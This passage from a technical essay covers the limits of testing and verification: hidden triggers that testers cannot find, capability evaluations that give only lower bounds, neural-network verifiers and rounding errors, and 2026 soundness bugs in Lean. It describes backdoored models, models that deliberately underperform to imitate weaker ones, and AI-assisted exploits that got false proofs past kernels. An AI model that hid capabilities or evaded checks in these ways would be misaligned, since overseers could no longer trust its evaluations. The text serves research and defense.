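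Srivastava gives an example in which a share s = 0.001 of test inputs are triggers. Testers need 1,000 random inputs on average to find the first trigger. They have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one with 2,996 inputs and a 99 per cent chance with 4,606. More inputs raise this chance, but no number of random inputs makes it exactly 1.

Testers can also choose each input after seeing the earlier answers. Srivastava shows that this need not help by scattering the triggers at random, so that every new input has the same probability s of being one, however the testers choose it. The expected error in the worst case is then at least (sL/4)·(1 − ms). This is a much weaker limit, because triggers scattered in this way are as rare in use as in testing. With s = 0.001, m = 100 and L = 1, it is only about 0.0002, which matters only if a rare failure is very harmful. The argument also holds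 only if there are far more possible inputs in use than the testers can try, since otherwise they could test them all.

The gap between testing and use can be larger if someone can construct triggers with a secret key. Srivastava shows that every input in use could then be a trigger, while testers would have almost no chance of finding one with a feasible amount of computation. This result relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and it assumes that testers cannot run the model's trigger calculation themselves.

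These results all assume that the safe and unsafe models are identical outside the triggers and that the testers can't inspect the model or sample from actual use. They are worst-case results, so they don't show that ordinary training produces models with hidden triggers. If the testers could draw inputs from actual use, triggers would be as common in the tests as in use, and ordinary sampling would bound the rate of unsafe behavior.

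### Why capability tests do not give upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests of what an AI system can do give lower bounds on its ability but not upper bounds. Completing a task shows that the system can do it, but a system that fails might succeed with different prompts, further training or better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). Testers have no principled way of knowing whether they have drawn out its best performance.

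Their main example is a test of whether a model can exploit a common type of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5 per cent of the flaws. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71 per cent with one attempt at each flaw and 100 per cent with several. The first score was therefore compatible with any ability from 5 to 100 per cent, a range with a half-width of 47.5 percentage points. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that, on certain tasks, how testers elicit a model's abilities matters far more than which version they test. The paper argues that a claim about ability that leaves out these conditions is a claim about only one testing configuration.

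More effort by the testers doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model might hold back. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, analyses this by comparing the inputs that a model and its evaluator can each tell apart. If the model distinguishes everything the evaluator does, and more, it can ignore the extra differences and answer exactly as a less discerning model would. If the model can't tell apart two inputs that the evaluator can, it has to give both the same answer. An evaluator who tries both and requires a different answer to each will find the shortfall. Testing can therefore establish a minimum for what a model can distinguish, but it can establish a maximum only if the model doesn't hold back.

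Prompting a model harder therefore cannot expose a perfect imitation of a weaker model, though a more discerning evaluator can help when the imitation is imperfect. Mahran's result concerns a model's ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for a task but doesn't guarantee success. For example, a program that copies its input distinguishes all inputs without necessarily understanding any of them.

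The lower bound is also narrow in scope, because success on a test proves ability only on that test, under its conditions. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that benchmarks resemble the tasks best suited to modern reinforcement learning, so they can overestimate what a model does elsewhere. A high score may therefore overstate practical ability, and a low score may understate it.

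*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore recommends that developers publish their results as lower bounds, along with the elicitation methods they used, because another group with more computing power or better scaffolding may get more from the same model. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could, in principle, bound what human attackers can do with a model if the testers are reliably better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. Testers might have an advantage because they can retrain the model or use a version without safety training. The bound then depends on an assumption in A about the attackers' skill and resources. That assumption may fail if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Such a bound would also be of little use for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester found.

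### Testing every case

Testers can overcome the obstacle by testing every input the claim covers. If the claim covers only the million logged prompts, they can run the model on all of them. If the grading is correct and the model always answers a given prompt the same way, the reading equals the target quantity and the strict bound on the error is zero. This requires a thousand times as much testing as the sample of 1,000.

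Checking every input soon becomes impractical as the set of possible inputs grows. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, and checking a billion of them per second would take almost 600 years. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about 10^94 possible prompts of just 20 fragments. A company can reduce the number of possible inputs by restricting the system, for example by letting the model receive only prompts from a tested list, but it then loses most of the flexibility of a language model.

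Even a complete test relies on the assumption that only the listed inputs affect the output. Mahran states this assumption explicitly by excluding any memory that carries over from one test to the next. If a model uses a random seed to pick its words, the seed is part of the input, so testing each prompt once leaves most combinations of prompt and seed untested.

### Limiting how fast behaviour changes

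Testers can leave gaps between their inputs if they know how much the behaviour can change across a gap. Suppose a quantity changes by at most K for each unit of distance between inputs (Lipschitz continuity). If testers measure it exactly at points a distance h apart, every input in between is at most h/2 from a measured point. Using the nearest measurement as the estimate then gives an error of at most Kh/2.

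For example, suppose a scale's offset changes by at most 0.1 g per degree. If a technician measures it at −5, 5, 15, 25 and 35 °C, every temperature from −10 to 40 °C is within 5 degrees of a measured one, so the error in the offset is at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 g. By the half-width test, these measurements can't guarantee a smaller bound. If the readings at 5 and 15 °C are equal, the offset at 10 °C could still be 0.5 g higher or lower.

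The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of factors. If five points cover the range of one factor, a full grid for ten factors needs 5^10 points, or almost 10 million, and a grid for twenty needs about 10^14. Bounding only the average over all inputs hardly helps. If distance means the largest change in any one factor, the guaranteed error of the average on a grid with d factors is d/(d + 1) times Kh/2, which for ten factors is only 9 per cent smaller than Kh/2. Random sampling avoids this growth. For a score between 0 and 1, a thousand random inputs give the same rate bound on the average for any number of factors.

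Krieg cites a proof that the number of measurements needed can grow exponentially with the number of factors, even for infinitely smooth functions whose derivatives all stay below a fixed limit. Assumptions about structure can help more than assumptions about smoothness. For example, the number of measurements can remain manageable if the quantity is a sum of parts that each depend on only a few factors.

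For language models, it isn't clear how to measure the distance between prompts. Adding the word "not" is a small change to the text but can reverse the correct answer. Testing can show that an assumed K is too small, by finding two nearby inputs with very different results. No finite set of tests can show that K is large enough, because a sudden change could lie between the tested points. Evidence for that has to come from how the system works.

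### Inspecting the system's internals

Two models that give the same answers in every test may still differ internally, so inspecting their internals can distinguish situations that their behaviour doesn't. Researchers often do this with a probe, a small program that looks for a particular pattern in a model's internal activity. The half-width test applies to the probe too, because it is also an instrument. Mahran points out that if a probe gives the same reading for the internal states that two inputs produce, it can't prove that the model fails to distinguish those inputs.

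An imperfect probe can at best bound the rate of triggers. Srivastava measures a probe's quality as its detection rate on triggers plus its rate of correctly clearing other inputs, minus 1. A probe that is right 90 per cent of the time on both has a quality of 0.8, and one that guesses has a quality of 0. The number of samples needed to estimate how common triggers are grows with the inverse square of this quality. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the share of triggers to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 1,150 samples from actual use if the quality is 0.8, and about 18,400 if it is 0.2. The testers must also know the probe's two accuracy rates, which they can measure only if they already have examples of triggers.

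With complete access, two models that behave differently cannot produce the same readings, because a model's weights and code, together with the input and any random seed, determine its output. But running the model on every input would still take too much computation. Some methods avoid this by using a network's weights to compute a bound on its outputs for a whole range of inputs at once.

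## Deriving the bound from the instrument's parts

An engineer can bound a weighing scale's error by bounding the error from each part and working out how those errors combine. The same method applies to a neural network because it consists of many simple calculations. Either bound covers only the causes of error that someone has listed.

### Error budgets

An error budget lists an instrument's causes of error with a limit for each. Suppose a scale's zero offset contributes at most 0.5 g, temperature 0.3 g, the slope of the counter 0.2 g and rounding 0.1 g. The total error is the sum of the four errors, so in the worst case it is

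0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.1 g.

This is a strict bound if each limit is strict and the list is complete.

Some limits must first be converted into an error in the reading. If the reading shifts by at most 0.012 g for each degree away from 15 °C, temperatures from −10 to 40 °C contribute an error of at most 0.012 × 25 = 0.3 g. The calculation must use the largest rate anywhere in the range, because the rate at a typical temperature could understate the error at the extremes.

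Laboratories more often take the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.62 g.

If the four entries are standard deviations and the errors are uncorrelated, 0.62 g is the standard deviation of the total. If the entries are limits, the total can exceed 0.62 g, because the offset and the temperature error alone can add up to 0.8 g. It does so about 8 per cent of the time if the four errors are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere within its limits.

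Independence helps most when there are many small errors. If 100 errors are each at most 0.1 g, the strict bound on their total is 10 g. If they are also independent and average zero, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a total above 4 g to 2·exp(−8), or about 0.07 per cent. The strict bound stays at 10 g because independent errors can still all reach their limits together. Lowering the strict bound requires an assumption that rules out some combinations of errors. For example, if the first scale's offset and temperature errors always had opposite signs, they could not exceed 0.5 g together, and the scale's strict bound would fall from 1.1 g to 0.8 g.

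Reyes (2022), in *Metrological Challenges of Practical Computer-Enhanced Measurements*, treats errors as independent when they arise mostly inside each instrument. When outside conditions dominate, people often know nothing about how the errors are related. Many systems now have errors of both kinds. Suppose the four entries are standard deviations, and only the correlation between the first two is unknown. In the worst case those two add directly, and the total is √((0.5 + 0.3)² + 0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.83 g.

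Rate bounds can be added even when the errors are not independent. In the test suite that samples 1,000 prompts, the sampling error exceeds 0.05 with probability at most 0.013. Suppose the graders' mistakes shift the reading by more than 0.01 with probability at most 0.002. The total error then exceeds 0.06 with probability at most 0.015, because it can exceed 0.06 only if at least one of the two errors exceeds its own limit.

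### The dispute over maximum possible error

The hardest entry in an error budget is a fixed offset of unknown size. Colclough (1987), in *Two Theories of Experimental Error*, argued that experimenters should give such an error a maximum possible size instead of a probability distribution. At the time, international practice was moving toward probability distributions.

A standard deviation describes scatter around an average, so it can't show that the average is wrong. Everyone who follows the same experimental procedure may share the same bias. Two systematic errors of up to ±a can therefore combine to ±2a, whereas the root of the sum of squares gives only ±1.41a. If both errors lie near the same limit, nearly every result falls outside the smaller range. Colclough compared this to betting on several dice with unknown biases, where nobody would assume that the biases average out to zero.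 A distribution that expresses someone's beliefs doesn't solve the problem, because experimenters never collect the data that would correct the distribution.

Colclough's own procedure adds the systematic limits, combines the random errors by the root of the sum of their squares, and considers the random scatter at each end of the systematic range. For example, systematic limits of 0.5 and 0.3 g add to 0.8 g, and normally distributed random errors with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1 g combine to 0.22 g. The total error stays within about 1.17 g at least 95 per cent of the time, wherever the fixed errors lie within their limits. This is a rate bound despite the phrase "maximum possible", because Colclough asked experimenters to choose a confidence level, such as 95 or 99 per cent, and to treat anything beyond it as inconceivable.

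Mainstream metrologists treat a degree of belief as a probability, so when they know only that an offset lies within ±a, they commonly give it a uniform distribution, which has a standard deviation of a/√3. The four-part budget then gives a standard deviation of 0.36 g. Twice that, 0.72 g, covers about 97 per cent of cases if the assumed distributions are right.

They also point out that whether an error is systematic depends on the use. The offset varies randomly for an inspector who tests a different scale each day, but it is fixed for a shop that owns one scale. The mainstream method does add shared errors directly. If ten bags are weighed on a scale with an offset of 0.5 g, the error in their total mass is 5 g. The 2008 guide that sets out this method was still part of the international handbook when JCGM published its 2023 introduction.

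A strict bound uses only the limits on the individual errors, so it doesn't depend on what probability means. Colclough was right that these limits have to be added together. But they need a firm basis, and Colclough conceded that experimenters' judgments of them are often arbitrary in difficult cases. A firm limit can come from a display's rounding step, but not from an expert's guess at the largest conceivable offset.

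### Interval arithmetic

In longer calculations, errors do more than add up. Interval arithmetic handles this by replacing each number with a range that contains it, and calculating with the ranges:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c].

When one range is subtracted from another, the lower bound of the result is the smallest value of the first range minus the largest value of the second, because this gives the smallest possible difference. The resulting range contains every value the calculation could produce, so the method is sound.

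A neural network is a long calculation of this kind. Each of its units, or neurons, multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and adds a constant. In a common design, the neuron then passes on the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Here is a small network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0.9 and 1.1:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h2 − 2·h1.

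The difference x1 − x2 lies in [−0.2, 0.2], so h1 lies in [0, 0.2]. The value x1 + x2 − 1 lies in [0.8, 1.2], and so does h2. Since 2·h1 lies in [0, 0.4], the output lies in [0.8 − 0.4, 1.2 − 0], which is [0.4, 1.2]. The output is therefore positive for every allowed pair of inputs.

The true range is [0.6, 1.2], with the minimum at x1 = 1.1 and x2 = 0.9. An output of 0.4 would need h2 = 0.8, which requires both inputs to be 0.9, and h1 = 0.2, which requires x1 to be 1.1. Interval arithmetic allows this impossible combination because it treats h1 and h2 as unrelated, so it can't prove that the output stays above 0.5.

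This looseness can grow quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin's *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) used interval arithmetic for some intermediate steps of a tighter method, which shifted the final bounds by about 4 to 6 units in a network with four layers of 256 neurons and by 750 to 792 in one with six. The bounds remained sound but were much too wide to be useful.

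### Certifying larger networks

Programs that prove properties of neural networks, called verifiers, get tighter bounds by keeping track of how each value depends on the inputs. A method called CROWN does this by placing a straight line above and below each neuron's bent graph. In the example, let z = x1 − x2. Since z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, h1 is never above the line 0.5z + 0.1. The other neuron is always positive, so h2 is exactly x1 + x2 − 1. Therefore

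output ≥ (x1 + x2 − 1) − 2(0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.1) = 2·x2 − 1.2 ≥ 0.6.

Here x1 cancels and the lower bound is exact. In larger networks, which have many bends, the straight lines usually leave a gap between the bound and the true value. The line below a neuron's graph can have any slope from 0 to 1, and a refinement called α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the tightest bounds. In the example, changing the slope from 1 to 0 lowers the upper bound on the output from 1.4 to 1.2, which is exact.

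If the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases (branch-and-bound). When x1 ≤ x2, h1 is zero and the output is x1 + x2 − 1, which lies in [0.8, 1.2]. When x1 ≥ x2, the output is 3·x2 − x1 − 1, and interval arithmetic gives [0.6, 1.4]. Splitting makes the lower bound of 0.6 exact, even with plain interval arithmetic.

The upper bound of 1.4 is loose because it doesn't use the condition x1 ≥ x2. The β-CROWN method uses such conditions by adding to the bound a multiple of a quantity that can't be negative, here x1 − x2. Adding it once gives output ≤ 2·x2 − 1 ≤ 1.2.

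Branch-and-bound settles any question of this kind about an ideal network, given enough splitting. But each neuron that could be either positive or zero can double the number of cases, so 100 such neurons could produce about 10^30. The problem is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Bound propagation without splitting is much faster, but it sometimes returns "unknown".

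Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports eleven. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combined all the methods above. Each set of problems had a total time limit of six hours, and one set used VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters.

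A typical problem is to prove that a classifier gives one particular image the same label after any small change to its pixels. The admissible set A then contains only that image's close neighbours, so each new image needs its own check.

Whether a verifier can handle a network depends on the network's shape as well as its number of weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN on a network with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons, or about 1.07 billion weights. The run needed 26.8 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor (GPU), or 13.5 on each of two. But this network had only one hidden layer, so it avoided the loosening of bounds that comes with depth. With branch-and-bound, the adjustable slopes take up more memory than the weights.

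### Attempts on language models

Language models are deep networks, and a later layer can magnify an earlier layer's error. *BlockCert* (2025) studies this in transformers, the design behind most language models, by approximating each block of layers separately. If the approximation of block i has an error of at most εᵢ, and each later block j magnifies errors by at most a factor Lⱼ, the final error is at most

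the sum over all i of εᵢ × (the product of Lⱼ for all j > i).

With 30 blocks and an error of 0.01 in each, the bound is 0.3 if no block magnifies errors. If each block can double them, the bound is over 10 million. *BlockCert* measures the block errors on a sample of prompts and largely assumes the limits on how much blocks magnify them, so it claims no formal guarantee for all inputs to a real language model.

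Other researchers are trying to tighten or avoid these calculations. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) works on tighter bounds for softmax, the step in a transformer that turns scores into weights that add up to 1. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes relating transformers to simpler computational models that theorists already understand. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) looks for probabilistic bounds. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verifiers to find a small part of a network that provably agrees with the whole across a range of inputs, but its experiments are on vision models.

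Even with tighter bounds, it would still be hard to state what to prove. "The label stays the same" is easy to write as a formula, but there is no accepted formula for "the answer is harmless".

### Compact proofs of model performance

A proof of a model's performance can be shorter if it uses an understanding of how the model works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models give larger numbers more weight and copy the number with the most weight. Each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4.

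There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could run each model on all of them. This gave an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent and took about 2^47 arithmetic operations per model. A second proof used the models' structure to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, and assumed the worst about the rest. It guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.31 per cent with about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer. A still shorter proof took about 2^21 operations but guaranteed only 70.2 per cent, and some cruder short proofs guaranteed almost nothing.

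These are strict bounds on each model's overall accuracy, but they don't show which answers are wrong. For a single answer to a randomly chosen input, 95.31 per cent is a rate bound with δ = 0.0469. Unlike a rate bound from sampling, it holds with certainty, because the proof accounts for every input.

The main obstacle is the same as in an error budget. A trained model contains many small irregularities that nobody can explain. Most have little effect, but unless we know how they combine, a proof has to assume that they all push towards a wrong answer. Gross and colleagues found that these worst-case errors can grow quickly across a model's components until the bound is useless. This is a serious problem for larger models, which have far more components.

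### When the computed network differs from the ideal one

The proofs about networks described so far mostly treat weights and outputs as real numbers. Computers usually use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round the rest. Double-precision numbers have 53 binary digits, so a computer rounds 2^53 + 1 to 2^53. Working from left to right, it therefore gets

2^53 + 1 − 2^53 = 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 = 1.

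The order in which a network adds numbers can depend on the processor, the software and the number of inputs it processes at once. This is why some language models' answers vary with server load.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that a bound that is correct for a network in exact arithmetic can be false when a computer runs it. Interval arithmetic that rounds each range outwards doesn't always prevent this. Evaluated left to right, 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 is exact at every step, so the resulting range contains only 1. A computer that evaluates 1 + 2^53 − 2^53 instead gets 0, which lies outside the range.

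To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues altered a handwritten-digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on how a computer ran it. One altered version classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly when a GPU processed them ten at a time, but only 0.11 per cent when the same software processed them one at a time.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. All eight failed when the altered behaviour depended on numerical precision. They also tested three versions of behaviour that depended on the order of additions, in increasing difficulty. All eight verifiers detected the easiest version, only DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono detected the middle one, and none reliably detected the hardest. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on the middle version to luck, because nothing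 in those four methods guarantees them.

Rounding also makes it hard to judge the verifiers' answers. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted a counterexample even if it slightly broke the stated conditions. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers ran each counterexample in one fixed version of the software and required its input to meet the conditions exactly. A counterexample whose output was off by at most 0.0001 still earned points, but it couldn't count against another tool's proof. This makes the scoring reproducible, although a borderline case could still come out differently on another computer.

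### Repairs and their costs

One fix is to derive the bound for the exact calculation the computer will perform. Szász and colleagues note that bound propagation is sound for a deployed network if the order of operations is known and fixed, and the propagation follows that order and the computer's precision and rounding rules. The processor, the software and the number of inputs handled at once then become part of A. A company that certifies a monitor on one machine can't assume the certificate holds on another. A bound that covered every possible order would probably take too much computation.

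Another repair adds rounding to the error budget. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, starts from a simple test for classifiers. Let m be the gap between the network's highest output and its next highest, and suppose this gap can shrink by at most L for each unit of change in the input. In real-number arithmetic, the label can't change within a distance d if

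m > L·d.

Such a test is cautious because L usually overestimates how fast the gap shrinks, but this caution does not always cover rounding errors. Murray found false certificates from a formally verified program that did its own calculations in exact fractions. For three ordinary image classifiers, they appeared only at distances below about 0.000002, far smaller than the usual 0.141 to 0.3. Murray then altered the weights to amplify rounding errors, which lowered each classifier's accuracy by less than two percentage points. At the usual distances, the three altered classifiers had false certificates for 24, 204 and 370 of the certified test images.

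Murray's new test requires m > L·d + D, where D is an upper bound on how much rounding can change the gap for any input within distance d. The test rejected all the known false certificates and certified nothing for the altered classifiers. Because it is stricter, it also certifies fewer inputs for ordinary classifiers. Developers can recover some of the lost certifications by running the network at higher precision before deployment and measuring the rounding errors. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified at single precision (32 bits per number).

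| Task | Ignoring rounding | Including rounding | Including rounding, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

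The large loss on photographs comes from the task, not the size of the network, since the 62-class character network has the same architecture and loses little. The test takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-off calculation of a few seconds to a few minutes. A proof checker has confirmed the theory, but the program that applies it is unverified, though Murray checked part of the program against a verified one.

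The guarantee also assumes standard rounding rules, which special-purpose chips may not follow. Numerical precision matters even more. At 64 bits per number, accounting for rounding error did not reduce the number of certificates on these tasks, but at 16 bits the test certified nothing. Developers usually run large language models at 16 bits or fewer.

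## Proof checkers, and the errors found in Lean in 2026

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and checks whether every step follows by the rules of logic. Researchers use proof checkers for theorems in pure mathematics and derivations of error bounds, such as Murray's theory of rounding in neural networks. The reading is a yes or a no, and the target quantity is whether the stated theorem follows from the axioms. Designers aim for soundness, which means that the checker never accepts a false statement. In 2026, people working with AI models found several faults that let false statements through in Lean, the most popular checker among mathematicians.

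### How a small kernel checks a large proof

A formal proof spells out every step down to the axioms, so it can be very long. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

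In Lean, a person or an AI model writes a script, and a large program called the elaborator expands it into a complete proof. A much smaller program, the kernel, checks that proof before Lean accepts the theorem. People can therefore trust the result without reading the script, even if its author or the elaborator is unreliable.

The kernel works by comparing types. In most programming languages, a type describes what kind of thing an expression is, such as a whole number or a list. In Lean, a statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function f that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If a is a proof of A, then f(a) is a proof of B. To check f(a), the kernel compares the type of a with the type of input that f takes. If a is a proof of another statement, C, the types don't match and the kernel must reject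 the proof. The kernel checks an entire proof by doing this for every expression in it. This takes no mathematical insight, so the kernel can be far simpler than the software that finds proofs.

A kernel that makes these comparisons correctly is sound but not complete, because it can reject a valid proof that needs too much memory or nests expressions too deeply. Since September 2026, Lean's kernel has also limited each whole number it computes to 128 megabytes of storage, unless the user raises the limit. A rejection therefore doesn't show that the proof is wrong or that the statement is false.

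This one-sided guarantee is useful to people who search for proofs with AI. Selecting the attempts that pass a check finds the check's rare errors, but a sound proof checker never accepts a proof of a false statement, however long the search.

### The assumptions behind a yes

The guarantee depends first on the logic being consistent, because every statement has a proof in an inconsistent system. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier work showing that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when a certain version of set theory is. That version consists of the standard axioms, ZFC, plus the assumption that there are infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sizes too large to construct from smaller ones. Bresolin and Mamino prove that the two systems can also prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. By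 Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system this strong can't prove its own consistency. Any proof that Lean's logic is consistent must therefore rely on a further assumption, such as the consistency of that version of set theory.

The kernel also has to apply the logic correctly, and the compiler that built it, the runtime (the supporting code that manages memory and large numbers), the operating system and the processor all have to work correctly. A single fault can void the whole guarantee, because if someone can get the kernel to accept a proof of False, a statement that Lean defines to have no proof, they can use it to prove any other statement.

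Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean builds the proof, and a malicious program could interfere with a kernel running in the same process. Exporting the finished proof to a file and checking it separately is safer.

Finally, the formal statement has to mean what its readers think it means. The kernel only checks the proof against the formal statement, so it can't detect when that statement differs from what people intended.

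*Comparator*, the documentation for a Lean tool that checks other people's proofs, lists these assumptions. The user writes a "challenge" file that states the theorem without proving it, and the submitter provides a "solution" file. The tool builds both files in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. It confirms that both files state the same theorem using the same definitions, checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and passes the proof to the kernel. The result holds if the user trusts the challenge file and everything it imports, has not already compiled the solution on the same machine, and has a working sandbox and a correct kernel. Users can also run nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, in which case only one of the two kernels needs to be correct.

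How many of these precautions are needed depends on who wrote the proof. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, says the check marks in Lean's editor are enough for everyday work. It recommends comparator for any proof that may be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Earlier in 2026, a search with Claude, Anthropic's language model, found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. In July, Patrick Hulin, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug in Lean that could make its kernel accept any theorem. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the notes for the 22 July release that fixed the bug, the attack worked only if the submitter's program ran in the same process as the kernel. Such programs already had cruder ways to get bad proofs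 accepted, and the bug did not affect people who checked proofs in isolation.

The next bug did affect them. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The "disproof" passed both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda.

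Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that two unrelated bugs made this possible. The bug in the official kernel involved nested inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. The type is nested if its definition puts it inside another type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles such a definition by generating a simpler auxiliary type. If the original contained a parameter that its fields never used, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked it. An expression that violated the typing rules could therefore be used as that parameter without being detected.

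Nanoda did check that expression, but its old version did not verify the name of a type when an expression extracted a field from a structure. The false proof combined the two faults by putting an expression that exploited nanoda's fault where the official kernel did not check.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug on 28 July. Lean's developers published a fix an hour later. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug earlier, and a fix had been available for a week, so the current version of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

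The episode violated the assumption that at least one of the two kernels was correct. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the bug worked even against comparator, and urges people who check possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean. The same bug affected lean4lean, another kernel, because its author had copied the official kernel's treatment of inductive types, and a second kernel adds little protection against a mistake it inherits from the first.

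### A dispute about the size of the kernel

The elaborator would have caught the faulty expression, so the attack had to send its definition directly to the kernel. Some people therefore suggested restricting the programs that Lean files may contain. De Moura rejects this because an attacker can also bypass the elaborator by writing compiled files or modifying memory. Restricting these programs would make soundness depend on a component that nobody designed to be trustworthy. In his view, the kernel has to reject bad definitions without relying on other components, and it has to run in its own process.

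Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, makes a more basic criticism in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), where he argues that Lean's kernel contains too much. It has built-in rules for inductive types, while systems such as Isabelle and HOL Light construct these types from a few simple principles. The construction takes a lot of tedious work, but it happens outside the kernel, so a mistake in it can't lead to a contradiction.

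Isabelle and HOL Light don't need to store a complete proof. Their programming language lets only the kernel's rules create an object of the type "theorem", so the existence of such an object shows that it was derived using those rules. Lean stores the complete proof, partly so that other programs can recheck it. Paulson doubts that this is worthwhile. On 30 July, he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

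De Moura's postmortem gave some counterexamples two days later. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to look for more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all the ones he found. Selsam was searching for bugs deliberately, so these cases don't show that nanoda has ever stopped a false theorem that mathematicians would otherwise have believed. Paulson's argument for small kernels still holds, because fewer built-in rules leave fewer places for a mistake. He says that Isabelle, his own system, has had soundness bugs too.

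### The August bug hunt

Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), published on 10 August, lists twelve changes to the kernel, including fixes for the July bugs and for Selsam's first findings. Five of the changes fix definite soundness problems. Only two of these problems, the Collatz bug and a fault in recognizing whether a type is a proposition, affected people who used comparator. The other three needed the submitter's program to run alongside the kernel, or otherwise stopped working once the proof was exported. The remaining changes fix lesser problems or add precautionary checks.

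Selsam continued the search with OpenAI's internal models and found three more ways to prove False, which Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes.

One error involved the kernel's test of whether two expressions are equal by definition. This test is sound but incomplete, so it can confirm that x equals y and that y equals z but fail to confirm that x equals z. To save time, the kernel stored positive results in a way that automatically combined them. The result of a test could then depend on earlier tests, and a carefully built input could exploit the inconsistency. An OpenAI agent produced two different attacks from this fault, and Nanoda caught both.

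Another fault was in a test of whether a type is a proposition. Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so the kernel must stop anyone from extracting different data from different proofs of the same proposition. When the test could not determine the kind of type, it returned "no" instead of rejecting the input, and the kernel then skipped this safeguard. The wrong answer would have been harmless if the kernel had used "no" only to reject things, but here the kernel used it to allow the extraction. Nanoda had the same fault and also accepted the false proof.

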